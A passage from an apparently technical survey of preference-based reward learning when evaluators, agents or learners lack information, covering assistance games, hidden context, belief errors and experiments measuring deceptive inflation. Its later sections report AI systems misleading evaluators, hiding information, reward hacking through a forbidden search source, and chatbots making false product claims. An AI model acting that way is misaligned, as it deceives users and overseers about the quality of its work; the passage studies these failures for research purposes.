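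Response times look more promising as a remedy for pooling. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) estimates a group's average preference from anonymous choices, using 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The response times retained information about that average that the choices had lost.

### Judging a clip by what comes next

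Christiano and colleagues' learner assumed that people judged each short clip by adding up the rewards within it, but people also care about what is likely to happen after the clip ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the example of two fast cars near a brick wall. One is about to crash, and the other escapes a crash with a scrape. Adding up the rewards favors the car that is about to crash, because only the other car has lost any reward so far.

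Marklund and Van Roy assume instead that the evaluator gives a segment with states s₀, s₁, …, s_T the score

r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_{T−1}) + V(s_T),

where V(s_T) is the value the evaluator expects to follow from the last state. In their full model, r can depend on actions too. They call the score the *bootstrapped return* and put the difference between two scores into the sigmoid as usual.

V can be wrong. In one of their examples, a robot on a grid has to reach a treasure quickly. One segment has a reward of −1 and ends at the left edge, and the other has a reward of −2 and ends closer to the treasure. Suppose an evaluator expects a further reward of 8 from the position near the treasure. If they think the left edge is a dead end worth 3, the segments score 2 and 6. If they wrongly believe that the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right, they might value the edge at 10,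 and the scores become 9 and 6.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that a learner can recover the evaluator's goals from such choices without knowing their beliefs, and even if those beliefs are false. Their *alignment theorem* has two conditions:

- A reward function describes what the evaluator wants from complete, never-ending futures.
- The evaluator prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it. They imagine the same behavior and the same rules of the environment after every segment, and believe that the starting point has no effect on how often each state occurs in the long run.

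Some pair of functions r and V then explains the evaluator's preferences between segments, and in every such pair, r ranks all futures as the evaluator would. The proof compares segments that end in the same state. V is equal for both, so it cancels, and the preference depends only on the rewards. Comparisons of long segments then reveal the relative sizes of the differences between rewards. If ten steps in some state are worth as much as three in the best state and seven in the worst, its reward lies 30% of the way from worst to best. This works even for evaluators who never make mistakes, although their choices between a fixed set of complete episodes would reveal only the order of those episodes.

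The conditions are strict. The proof compares arbitrary sequences of states, including ones the environment could never produce, and the long-run requirement excludes evaluators who believe a mistake could do permanent damage. The recovered reward may also differ from the true one by a constant. This is harmless if the task never ends, but *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* points out that a constant can change which policy is best in tasks that can end early.

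In a simulation, Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a 25-cell grid with a reward of 1 in the top right corner. One simulated evaluator knew that the robot couldn't pass through walls, and the other believed that it could. The learner recovered the same reward from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons of short segments to reduce the typical error to 0.1. Multiplying V by 2, 4 or 8 slowed learning, and comparing only segments that ended in the same state sped it up. Both evaluators followed the assumed choice rule exactly, so the simulation doesn't show that people do.

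### What happens if the learner ignores the future

A learner that assumes evaluators add up the rewards in each clip will mistake the prospect of later reward for reward already earned. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, demonstrate this with three states, which we can call a corridor (reward 0), a ladder (−1) and a prize (say, 20). An agent that tries to leave the corridor reaches the ladder one time in ten. From the ladder it can either stay or go on to the prize, after which it returns to the corridor. Always moving on gives an average reward of 1.58 per step, while staying on the ladder gives −1, the worst possible average.

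An evaluator who understands all this values being on the ladder 15.8 more than being in the corridor, because the prize is near, and being at the prize 18.4 more. Marklund and colleagues prove that if evaluators compare single moves from the same state, the naive learner adopts these values as rewards, up to a constant. If the corridor's reward is set to 0, staying on the ladder earns 15.8 per step and always moving on averages 2.9, so the agent stays on the ladder.

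Potential shaping would have avoided this. Here the agent receives the ladder's value again at every step, like the cyclist who rode in circles. Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in a 2018 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder instead of fetching a key. The evaluator in the three-state example sees the whole segment and has correct beliefs, so the failure can occur without hidden facts or false beliefs.

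Whether people judge clips by their total reward or by how promising they look depends partly on how the question is presented. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), 124 people learned the rewards of a delivery game and then compared routes. Some saw each route's total reward, others saw its *regret*, which is how far its decisions fell short of the best ones, and a control group saw neither. Each display shifted choices towards the quantity shown. For routes with the same start in a game without chance, regret gives the same choices as the bootstrapped return with a correct V. Training people to use either quantity also shifted their choices towards it, but only the training in adding up rewards carried over to a different game.

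### Telling the models apart

The models can produce similar choices for different reasons:

| | Belief matrix | Limited attention | Truncated view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the evaluator misses the outcome | It isn't on the screen | It takes too much effort to find | It comes after the clip ends |
| What determines the log-odds | Difference in expected return | Default, plus attention times true difference | Difference in reward shown plus expected future |
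| Sum around a loop | Zero | Usually not zero | Zero |
| What the learner must know in advance | The evaluator's beliefs | Attention and defaults, or restrictions on them | That the choice rule is correct |
| Likely failure of a naive learner | Deceptive inflation or overjustification | Wrong rankings and tolerance of hard-to-find flaws | Lingering in promising states |

The truncated view is close to a special case of the belief matrix, with the clip as the observation and the clip plus its continuation as the state sequence. The evaluator is certain about the clip, and their beliefs about the rest depend only on the clip's last state. This is why Marklund and Van Roy's learner can infer V from the choices, while Lang and colleagues have to assume that their learner has access to B. If the evaluator can't see everything in the clip, V no longer captures all of their beliefs. Marklund and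 Van Roy leave that case open and suggest combining the two models.

Loop sums can help detect uneven attention if the comparisons come from one evaluator and the learner knows what was on the screen each time. Otherwise, pooled evaluators or random observations can produce the same pattern. A sum of zero doesn't rule out limited attention, since attention may be low but equal for all pairs.

Changing the evaluator's situation would provide more direct evidence. Suppose the true returns of a skipped installation and a hidden failure differ by 6. If neither log contains an error message, the evaluator picks each half the time, however long they look. If the error message is on line 4,000 and m is 0.02, they pick the skipped attempt 53% of the time, and enough extra time to raise m to 0.1 would increase this to 65%. Without defaults, extra attention can increase a majority but never reverse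 it. A reversal would suggest that the evaluator's beliefs had changed, for example because the extra time helped them understand what they were reading.

To test for a truncated view, one could tell half the evaluators that the robot can pass through walls. Their choices should change, but only when the segments they compare end in different places. One could also show evaluators what happens next, as *RLHS* (2025) does for chatbots that give advice by letting evaluators see a simulated outcome before they rate the conversation. If their ratings change, the original ratings depended on a forecast, which the chatbot could have influenced.

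## Models in which the agent or the learner also lacks information

In the model from Lang and colleagues, only the evaluator has a limited view. The agent always knows the current state, and the learner knows what happened in every episode. Real systems often satisfy neither condition. A software assistant may not know which hardware a user has, and a company that pools thousands of comparisons may not know who made them. Several models relax these assumptions, and the easiest way to choose among them is by who lacks which information.

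*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a human and an assistant who share a goal but each see only part of the situation. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) models an evaluator whose internal state, such as a mood, changes during an episode and is hidden from the learner. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies facts that influence evaluators' choices but are missing from the learner's data. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) covers the case where nobody sees the state and the learner has to infer it with an estimated model.

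| Model | Who lacks what | Does deceptive inflation have a meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues | Evaluator: part of the outcome | Yes |
| Emmons and colleagues | Human and assistant: part of the state. Assistant: the human's goal | Yes, once the human's beliefs are specified |
| Kausik and colleagues | Learner: the evaluator's internal state | Only if one adds a separate true return |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | Learner: the context of each choice | Only if the context includes evaluators' beliefs |
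| Zolnouri and Cayci | Everyone: the state. Learner: the exact model | Yes, if the evaluator's model can be wrong |

Three other models from 2025 and 2026 belong near the top row. In the models by Lang and Forré and by Li and colleagues, the evaluator again lacks information. In Xing's model of limited attention, the learner also doesn't know how closely the evaluator looked.

### Why a helpful assistant may hide information

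Emmons and colleagues use a *partially observable assistance game*. The human and the assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows which goal the reward is based on. Each has their own observations, and both can act. An *optimal pair* is a human policy and an assistant policy that together achieve the highest possible expected return. RLHF is a special case in which the human watches pairs of episodes and can only choose between them.

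A shared goal can be enough to make an assistant reveal its failures. In one example, logging is off, and the assistant can either try to install CUDA silently or switch logging on first. The installation works half the time either way. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 on average, so the human doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, the human runs it only after a success, for an average of 0.5. Because the assistant shares the human's payoff, the optimal assistant switches logging on, whereas a naive learner can train an assistant to hide its errors.

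An assistant *interferes* with observations if it takes one action when another would have had the same effect on the state and the reward but given the human a strictly more informative observation. One observation is strictly more informative than another if anyone could produce the second from the first by deleting details or adding noise, but not the first from the second.

Emmons and colleagues prove that if the human's observations reveal everything the assistant sees, some optimal pair involves no interfering actions. If the assistant has private information, in some cases every optimal pair involves them. In their example, a human asks for a list of available CUDA versions and will install one of them. Only some versions are compatible with the human's other software, and only the assistant knows which. It can't send messages, but it can remove versions from the list. If three versions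 are available and one is compatible, the human has a one in three chance of picking it from the full list, and removing the other two guarantees success.

This only appears to contradict the standard result in decision theory that extra information never makes a single decision-maker worse off on average, since they can ignore it. What a list tells the human depends on the rule that produced it. If the human knows that the assistant deletes exactly the incompatible versions, they can tell from the shortened list which versions are compatible, which the full list doesn't show. If they know only that the assistant deleted two particular entries, they have lost information.

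Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, which accounts for how the assistant's actions depend on what it has seen. They prove that some optimal pair of policies always avoids this kind of interference. The main step resembles the argument for a single decision-maker. If the assistant switches to a more informative policy, the human can recreate the old observations from the new ones and act as before, so the pair does no worse after the switch.

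The assistant also does not need to delete entries if it can tell the human what it knows. The proof assumes that communication is effortless and unlimited. In practice, messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect the problem to persist even when the assistant can send text.

Another incentive comes from the assistant's ignorance of the human's goal. Suppose the human picks one of two machines on a computing cluster, and the assistant later picks one for the human with ten times as much at stake. The assistant needs to know whether the human prefers machines built for graphics processors (GPUs) or for ordinary processors (CPUs). Both machines now on offer are CPU machines that differ only in brand, so a human who picks the better brand gains 1 but reveals nothing about this preference. If the assistant considers both preferences equally likely,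 its later choice earns 5 on average, for a total of 6. If it makes one of the CPU machines look like a GPU machine, the human's choice reveals the preference. The human then gets the better brand only half the time, but the later choice earns the full 10, for an average total of 10.5.

The human could achieve the same total without any interference by using the choice as a code, for example by picking the left-hand machine to mean "GPU". This is optimal play, but people seem unlikely to choose a machine they don't want in order to send a signal. A simpler remedy is a channel through which the human can state the preference. Messages from the agent to the human don't help, because the human already has the information that the agent lacks.

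Human error creates a further incentive, even when neither side has private information. Suppose the human must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show either a manual page, which reveals the exact values, or a summary, which reveals only which setting is better. A human who follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 does slightly better with the summary:

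- manual page: ½ × 7 × σ(7) + ½ × 1 × σ(1) = 3.86
- summary: 4 × σ(4) = 3.93

With the manual page, the human sometimes learns that the gap is only 1, and then picks the worse setting 27% of the time. With the summary, the human knows only that the expected gap is 4, and picks the worse setting 2% of the time. The ranking depends on β. With β = 0.1, the manual page is worth 2.60 and the summary 2.39, because this human errs so often that learning of the gap of 7 helps more than learning of the gap of 1 hurts. A human who makes no mistakes gets 4 from either page, so the incentive disappears under optimal play. Adding a communication channel would not remove it, because neither side has anything to tell the other.

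Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which the assistant must weigh the human's information against its own. Each of five products is worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees one number for every product, while the assistant sees the other number for, say, two products and can hide any of the five. If the human chooses almost at random, the assistant should hide four products, leaving only its own choice. This raises the average value of the chosen product from 1 to about 1.21. If the human reliably picks the highest visible number, the assistant should hide one product, which gives an average of 1.35. Hiding none gives 1.33, and hiding four is worse than that. When the assistant has no private information, each additional hidden product lowers the average.

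### Interference without inflation

Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form correct probabilities. Interference leaves this human less certain but not misled on average. For this human, as for any perfect Bayesian who knows the policy, J_obs equals J, so a worse policy cannot look better.

A human who doesn't know about the filtering may hold false beliefs without overestimating the return. Suppose that three CUDA versions are available and the assistant lists only the two compatible ones. The human assumes the list is complete and wrongly believes that the third version is unavailable. If the human knows only that at least one listed version is compatible, and considers the three remaining combinations of compatible and incompatible versions equally likely, they give each listed version a 2/3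 chance of working. They therefore expect a return of 2/3 but get 1. Because the human underestimates the return, the filtering doesn't count as deceptive inflation, even though it relies on a false belief.

Auditors therefore can't treat every hidden observation as a sign of a misaligned system. They would also have to check whether hiding it raised the evaluator's estimate above the true return. Emmons and colleagues suggest designing assistants to disclose when they filter information and to let users override the filter.

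### Evaluators whose internal state changes

In the model from Kausik and colleagues, the learner sees the environment's state, but the reward at each step also depends on the evaluator's internal state, which can depend on everything that has happened so far. For example, someone reading a long answer may become more or less confident with each sentence that it is leading to a useful conclusion. The evaluator gives feedback at some or all of the steps, by rating one episode or comparing two.

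The learner never observes the internal state and doesn't need to. Kausik and colleagues prove that averaging over the possible internal states, given the visible history, doesn't change the value of any policy. The resulting reward depends on the history instead of the current state alone. For most of their results, they also assume that the visible history fully determines the internal state, by some unknown rule from a known set of candidates.

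An agent that ignores the history can do much worse. Suppose an environment starts in state 1 and then moves to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability at every step. The evaluator rewards an episode with 1 if the agent takes action 2 until state 2 first appears, and action 1 from then on. An agent that remembers whether state 2 has appeared always earns 1. An agent that knows only the current state and the time can't earn more than 0.75 on average. If it is in state 1 at the third step, it can't tell whether it has stayed there all along and should take action 2, or has returned from state 2 and should take action 1. Each case occurs in a quarter of all episodes, so the agent must fail in at least a quarter of them.

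How quickly can a learner find a good policy? Kausik and colleagues measure this by *regret*, which is the total return lost over T episodes compared with always using the best policy. For ratings, the regret of one of their algorithms is at most of the order of

(pS√(HA) + D)√T,

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode, and p the number of steps with feedback. D measures how complicated the possible reward functions are. The average loss per episode shrinks like 1/√T, so four times as many episodes halve it. A learner that treated every history as a separate state would face far more cases. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, there are about 10¹⁶ histories.

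The term D can still be very large. Kausik and colleagues illustrate this with a combination lock that clicks at each digit if all the digits so far are correct. A lock with four digits and ten options for each has 10,000 combinations, but someone who can hear every click needs at most 40 attempts. D grows with the number of combinations, so the bound doesn't reflect this shortcut. Kausik and colleagues prove a better bound for another algorithm, which links its estimates at successive steps. If feedback comes only at the end, no algorithm can avoid the difficulty. This is a reason to ask evaluators about intermediate steps whenever early steps determine whether later ones can succeed.

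Comparisons add a complication when users are subject to both policies they compare. Treating the margin by which one policy beats the other as a rating to maximize would pair the best policy with the worst. Kausik and colleagues instead consider only policies that could still be optimal given the data, and compare the two whose difference is most uncertain.

None of these bounds protects against deceptive inflation, because the model has no true return apart from the evaluator's satisfaction. If an evaluator is pleased because they wrongly believe an answer is correct, this counts as success in the model. Defining deceptive inflation requires a separate return G that doesn't depend on the internal state. The model's own return then plays the role of G_obs, and low regret means that the learner quickly gets close to the highest possible J_obs. A reward that depends on the history can represent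 the observation return in the NumPy example, which one reward per state could not, so a learner of this kind would optimize appearances more accurately.

### Context that only the evaluators have

Sometimes the evaluators know something the learner doesn't. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Its developers ask users whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income US students. Most users have high incomes and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. Income is *hidden context*, meaning it affects users' choices but isn't in the learner's data.

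If 80% of users lose 1 from seeing the information and the other 20%, low-income students, gain 10, showing it is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 on average, yet 80% of the choices are against showing it. If the low-income students gained only 1, showing it would be worth −0.6, but the choices would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no learner can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

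They also determine what the usual fitting procedure produces instead. Let p(a, b) be the share of choices, pooled over all contexts, in which a beats b. The *Borda count* of an option, named after a voting rule, is its average share of wins against the other options. If every pair is equally common in the data, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count. This follows from the condition that the best-fitting scores û satisfy for every option a, if we ignore a small correction that keeps the scores finite:

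Σ σ(û(a) − û(c)) = Σ p(a, c), with both sums over all other options c.

The left-hand side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right-hand side is the number in the data. An option with a higher score than another has more predicted wins, because it does better against every shared rival and in their direct comparison. Since the predicted wins must equal the actual ones, the scores rank the options in the same order as the Borda counts.

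The rule explains the wrong ranking in Xing's example of uneven attention. Option A beats both rivals but wins only 60% of its comparisons on average, while B averages 64% because it easily beats C. Borda counting can pass over an option that beats every other option head to head, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists among the method's known defects. The paper also says the analogy with voting is limited because elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast range of answers and changes as developers collect data.

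Borda counting effectively replaces each person's utilities with ranks before averaging, so it gives little weight to strong preferences. This hurts the low-income students, but it could also stop a few people with extreme views from dominating. The ranking agrees with average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, and a mild extra condition holds. Borda counting also means that evaluators may gain by answering dishonestly, for example by always voting against their favorite's closest rival.

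To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a distribution of scores to each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on a dataset in which half the comparisons concerned helpfulness and half harmlessness, without telling the learner which was which. One version of the method attributed 53% of the variation in scores to the answers, compared with 89% when they trained it on the helpfulness data alone and 77% when they trained it on the harmlessness data alone.

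For prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one in 25% of cases. Another version of the method, which ranked answers by a pessimistic estimate from the fitted distribution, did so in 13%. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The method can detect conflicts between evaluators' standards but can't determine which standard is right.

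Deceptive inflation has no meaning in the grant example because nobody there has a false belief about the outcome. It does have meaning when the hidden context is what the evaluator saw, as when a fault deletes log messages at random. The evaluator then bases each choice on the return they expect, which can be compared with G. But the learner's scores rank outcomes by Borda count instead of average observation return, so a mistake may come from pooling the choices as well as from false beliefs.

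### Learners that must infer the state

Zolnouri and Cayci consider a learner that sees only noisy observations and the agent's actions. Like the perfectly rational evaluator described earlier, it updates its beliefs about the state after every observation, but it relies on a model that it has estimated from data. Errors in this model affect the learned reward through a chain:

1. The estimated transition and observation probabilities differ from the true ones.
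2. The learner's beliefs therefore differ from those that the true model would give.
3. The learner describes each episode by adding up the features it expects its states to have, so these descriptions are wrong too.
4. Fitting the Boltzmann rule to the wrong descriptions gives the wrong weight to each feature in the reward.

Belief errors could build up over an episode, since each belief is based on the one before. Zolnouri and Cayci rule this out with a *mixing condition*. Let κ_P be the smallest overlap between the distributions of the next state from any two current states under the same action. An overlap of 1 means the distributions are identical, and 0 means they have no outcome in common. Let κ_Φ be the smallest overlap between the distributions of observations from any two states. The condition is

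α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

Each step then multiplies the bound on the expected belief error by α and adds a new error of at most c, which is proportional to the errors in the model. Adding up these contributions over t steps gives

expected belief error ≤ c(1 − αᵗ)/(1 − α).

In an example with four states, κ_P is 0.71 and κ_Φ is 0.32, so α is 0.88. The expected error therefore never exceeds about 8.4c, however long the episode is.

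The condition always holds if κ_P is at least 0.75, because past states then soon stop affecting the current state, which makes old errors in the belief irrelevant. If κ_P is 0.5, κ_Φ must be above two thirds, so observations must be fairly uninformative, because updating on a very informative observation can magnify a small error in the belief.

Environments with long memories can fail the condition even when those memories are useful. In the earlier example of a service that goes offline, the learner could infer the values of maintenance and of faults because maintenance tends to last longer. At each step, the service comes back online with probability 20% from maintenance and 80% from a fault. These two next-state distributions overlap by only 0.2, and online and offline states never produce the same observation, so α is at least 3.2. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee in this case,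 though belief errors may not grow, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

If the condition holds, the error in the learned reward has an upper bound with three parts. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, and with features of size at most 1, it is

√d/(ρ√N) + Tε/√ζ + r√ζ.

The part with N, the number of comparisons, is the ordinary sampling error for a reward with d features. The part with ε, the average belief error over an episode of T steps, comes from the inaccurate model. The remaining part comes from *regularization*, a correction of size ζ that keeps the analysis stable when the comparisons provide little information about some features. The number r limits the size of the reward weights. Zolnouri and Cayci choose ζ in proportion to ε when ε is small, so the model and regularization parts both scale with √ε. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the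 sampling error but leaves these two parts essentially unchanged, and halving them requires reducing the average belief error to a quarter of its size.

The bound can be very loose for long episodes. The factor ρ is the slope of the sigmoid at the largest possible difference in return, where evaluators almost always agree and their choices therefore give little information about the size of the difference. Raising rT from 1 to 5 lowers ρ from about 0.1 to about 0.00005, and this drop alone multiplies the number of comparisons needed for a given sampling error by about five million.

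The bound also doesn't resolve ambiguity. It measures errors mainly by their effect on the episodes in the data, so if a feature never differs between the compared episodes, the bound adds nothing to the assumed limit on that feature's weight. One still needs something like the rank test to check whether the comparisons determine the return.

Zolnouri and Cayci also show how to estimate the model itself from episodes whose states are hidden, if the starting estimate is close enough to the truth. Combined with the other results, this gives a bound that covers every step from the raw episodes to the learned reward. They check the predicted behavior in synthetic experiments, not with human evaluators.

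Their evaluators are unusually well informed, choosing as if they had seen the same observations and actions as the learner and knew the true model. If the agent's decisions also depend only on this shared history, the correct belief about the state is the same whatever the agent's policy, and with that belief J_obs equals J for every policy. No fixed belief could achieve this in the simplified installation example, where the evaluator can't see whether the assistant made an attempt.

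If the evaluator's own model is wrong, deceptive inflation becomes possible, but a bound on the evaluator's belief errors limits the damage. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, episodes last 100 steps, and the evaluator's average belief error is at most 0.02 under every policy. J_obs and J can then differ by at most 100 × 0.02 = 2. J_obs may overrate the policy that looks best by up to 2 and underrate the best policy by up to 2, so a learner that maximizes J_obs loses at most 4 compared with the best policy. This limit depends on the evaluator seeing the agent's actions, because otherwise even an evaluator with a perfect model of the environment can be badly wrong.

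## Checking trained language models for the predicted failures

Measuring overestimation and underestimation in a trained model requires the true return of each episode, ratings from evaluators with the same restricted view as those whose feedback trained the model, and a reference policy. These are easiest to obtain for tasks that a model either passes or fails. If a correct result has a return of 1 and an incorrect one 0, and an evaluator's approval counts as a rating of 1 and a rejection as 0, then J is the share of results that are correct and J_obs is the share that evaluators approve. E⁺ is the share that are wrong but approved, and E⁻ is the share that are correct but rejected.

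The true return usually comes from a fuller check of the same work, either by experts without a time limit or with a large set of tests. If this check misses some faults, it counts wrong results as correct, which makes E⁺ look too small and E⁻ too large.

The comparisons used in training can't supply the ratings, because they show only differences between returns. Evaluators have to judge each result on the same scale as the true return, for example by stating how likely it is to be correct. A yes-or-no answer is less precise. Someone who is 60% sure that a broken script works overestimates it by 0.6, but their approval would be recorded as an overestimate of 1.

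The theorem compares the trained policy with an optimal policy, which nobody has for a language model. Researchers can instead compare the trained model with the same model before training, which shows what changed, or with a copy trained on feedback from evaluators who saw more. If the two training runs are otherwise identical, the second comparison also shows whether the evaluators' restricted view caused the change.

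### A worked comparison

Suppose that several models each write 100 scripts. Evaluators read each script for ten minutes, and a full set of tests later shows which ones work. The numbers are invented:

| | Works, approved | Works, rejected (E⁻) | Fails, approved (E⁺) | Fails, rejected | J | J_obs | Relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 70 | 60 | |
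| Model A | 50 | 20 | 25 | 5 | 70 | 75 | Deceptive inflation |
| Model B | 60 | 2 | 8 | 30 | 62 | 68 | Overjustification |
| Model C | 68 | 4 | 10 | 18 | 72 | 78 | Neither |
| Model D | 75 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 85 | 84 | Neither |

Model A's scripts print a success message even when they fail. Model B adds a detailed explanation to every script and runs out of time on some of them. Model C also explains its scripts but finishes them. Model D is simply better at programming.

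Counting pages of explanation would not distinguish B from C. Both avoid most of the false rejections, and B is a case of overjustification only because J drops from 70 to 62. With 100 independent scripts per model, the standard error of the difference is 6.7 percentage points, so a drop of 8 could easily be chance. It would take about 280 scripts per model for the same drop to be twice its standard error. Model A's increase in false approvals is already almost three times its standard error.

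The verdict on C also depends on whether the return includes the time spent reading explanations, which the tests don't measure. If reading each explanation lowers the return by 5% of the value of a working script, C's true return falls from 72 to 67, below the reference, and C becomes a case of overjustification too.

Model D shows that the *false positive rate*, the share of failures that evaluators approve, can rise even when E⁺ falls. Evaluators approve 9 of D's 15 failures (60%), compared with 10 of the reference model's 30 (33%). The rate is higher because D no longer makes the mistakes that were easy to spot.

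Some studies report how often evaluators are wrong overall. That error rate is E⁺ + E⁻, while approvals minus correct results is E⁺ − E⁻. Combining the two gives

E⁺ = ½(error rate + approval rate − share correct)

E⁻ = ½(error rate − approval rate + share correct).

These equations are true by arithmetic, and so is the lemma that a policy which looks better but is worse must show at least one of the failures. Finding a failure in a model that looks better but is worse therefore doesn't confirm the theory. Experiments can show how often training produces such models, which failures occur, and how large they are.

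### False approvals before and after RLHF

The best-known measurement of this kind is now mainly of historical interest. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to solve programming problems. They compared each model before and after RLHF on 250 questions or problems. For the passages, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Neither group was told which version of the model had produced the output.

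Wen and colleagues tried two learned rewards for the passages, one based on human judgments of similar answers and a general one based on votes from Chatbot Arena. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
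|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Change in approvals, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Implied change in E⁺ | +11 | +8 | +14 |
| Implied change in E⁻ | +5 | −1 | 0 |

The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong, which avoids the problem in Model D. The implied changes follow from the equations above if correctness stayed the same. Wen and colleagues report that correctness barely increased. Each point of increase would lower the change in E⁺ by half a point and raise the change in E⁻ by the same amount.

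By these figures, all three trained models show deceptive inflation relative to their starting points, because both E⁺ and approvals rose. None shows overjustification, since correctness didn't fall.

The passage experiments fit Lang and colleagues' model only loosely. The evaluators could see the whole passage but had too little time to read it carefully, which is closer to Xing's model of limited attention. The reward for programs fits better because it depended only on a fixed, partial view, the results of two tests. It was also a fair substitute for a human evaluator, since its correlation with the evaluators' ratings (0.59) was close to the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

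The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. Carelessness doesn't explain the false approvals, since the evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, correctness improved and the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

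But it is doubtful that ordinary RLHF caused the change. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, meaning that a model could score well without doing the task. They fixed the bugs in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The original ratings may still describe the models that people judged, but they are weak evidence about what a sound training run would produce.

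### Changing what the evaluator sees

A more direct test of the theory is to train two copies of a model on feedback that differs only in what the evaluators saw. *RLHS* comes close to this. In its shopping task, a chatbot has a table of product features that the customer can't see. One copy learned from judgments made at the end of each conversation, and the other from judgments made after a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's requirement. A larger language model played the customers and evaluators during training.

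Afterwards, 200 people each shopped with one of the two chatbots. They rated it, found out whether anything they had bought met their requirement, and rated it again. Their true utility was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on the price.

| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on judgments after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
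| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

If we treat the second rating as the truth, the fall of 1.09 points estimates E⁺ − E⁻ on the rating scale for the first chatbot, and the estimate for the second is −0.02. The averages don't show how much of the difference comes from more overestimation and how much from less underestimation. Finding out would require adding up the falls and the rises in individual ratings separately. A conversation with a different model, also trained on immediate judgments, suggests overestimation, because that model falsely told a customer that two products had the 8K resolution the customer needed. People who bought nothing received no new information before rating again, so their second ratings can't show whether the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase.

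Whether this is deceptive inflation depends on which model is the reference. The definition requires a higher J_obs, and the first chatbot's initial rating was only 0.05 higher than the second's. With about 100 people in each group, the standard error is 0.14, so the two may have looked equally good. The untrained model is a clearer reference. In the simulations, immediate ratings rose during training while true utility fell, so the lemma implies at least one of the two failures. This experiment fits the theory better than the passage experiments because the customers lacked a decisive fact that more time with the conversation wouldn't have supplied.

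Li and colleagues varied what the evaluator could see of agents that answer questions by searching. The agents had access to a forbidden source that contained the correct answers. When trained only for task success, the largest of three models went from using this source for 0.1% of questions to using it for all of them. The share of questions it answered correctly without the source fell from 33% to zero. If following the rules is part of the task, the trained agent never succeeded, but its answers still earned full credit because the reward didn't depend on how it found them. It presented the forbidden material as ordinary search results only 5% of the time, so most of the overestimation of its performance involved no false statement.

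Letting the evaluator see more did not fix this by itself. Li and colleagues added a second language model as a monitor, which read the full record of each search and triggered penalties for violations. When the monitor stayed fixed during training, the three agents still used the forbidden source for 25%, 48% and 97% of questions. When the monitor trained alongside the agent, forbidden use fell to zero in all three, and the largest agent answered 47% of questions correctly within the rules. The monitor had access to the full record in both cases, so the results differed because of which violations it detected.

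Counting misleading phrases is easier but less informative. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In the shopping test, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering* (using true statements to mislead). The higher ratings are a rise in J_obs. E⁺ may also have risen through these phrases, but counting them doesn't measure E⁺, because an unverified claim may be true and a wary customer may discount it.

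### When training changes the evidence

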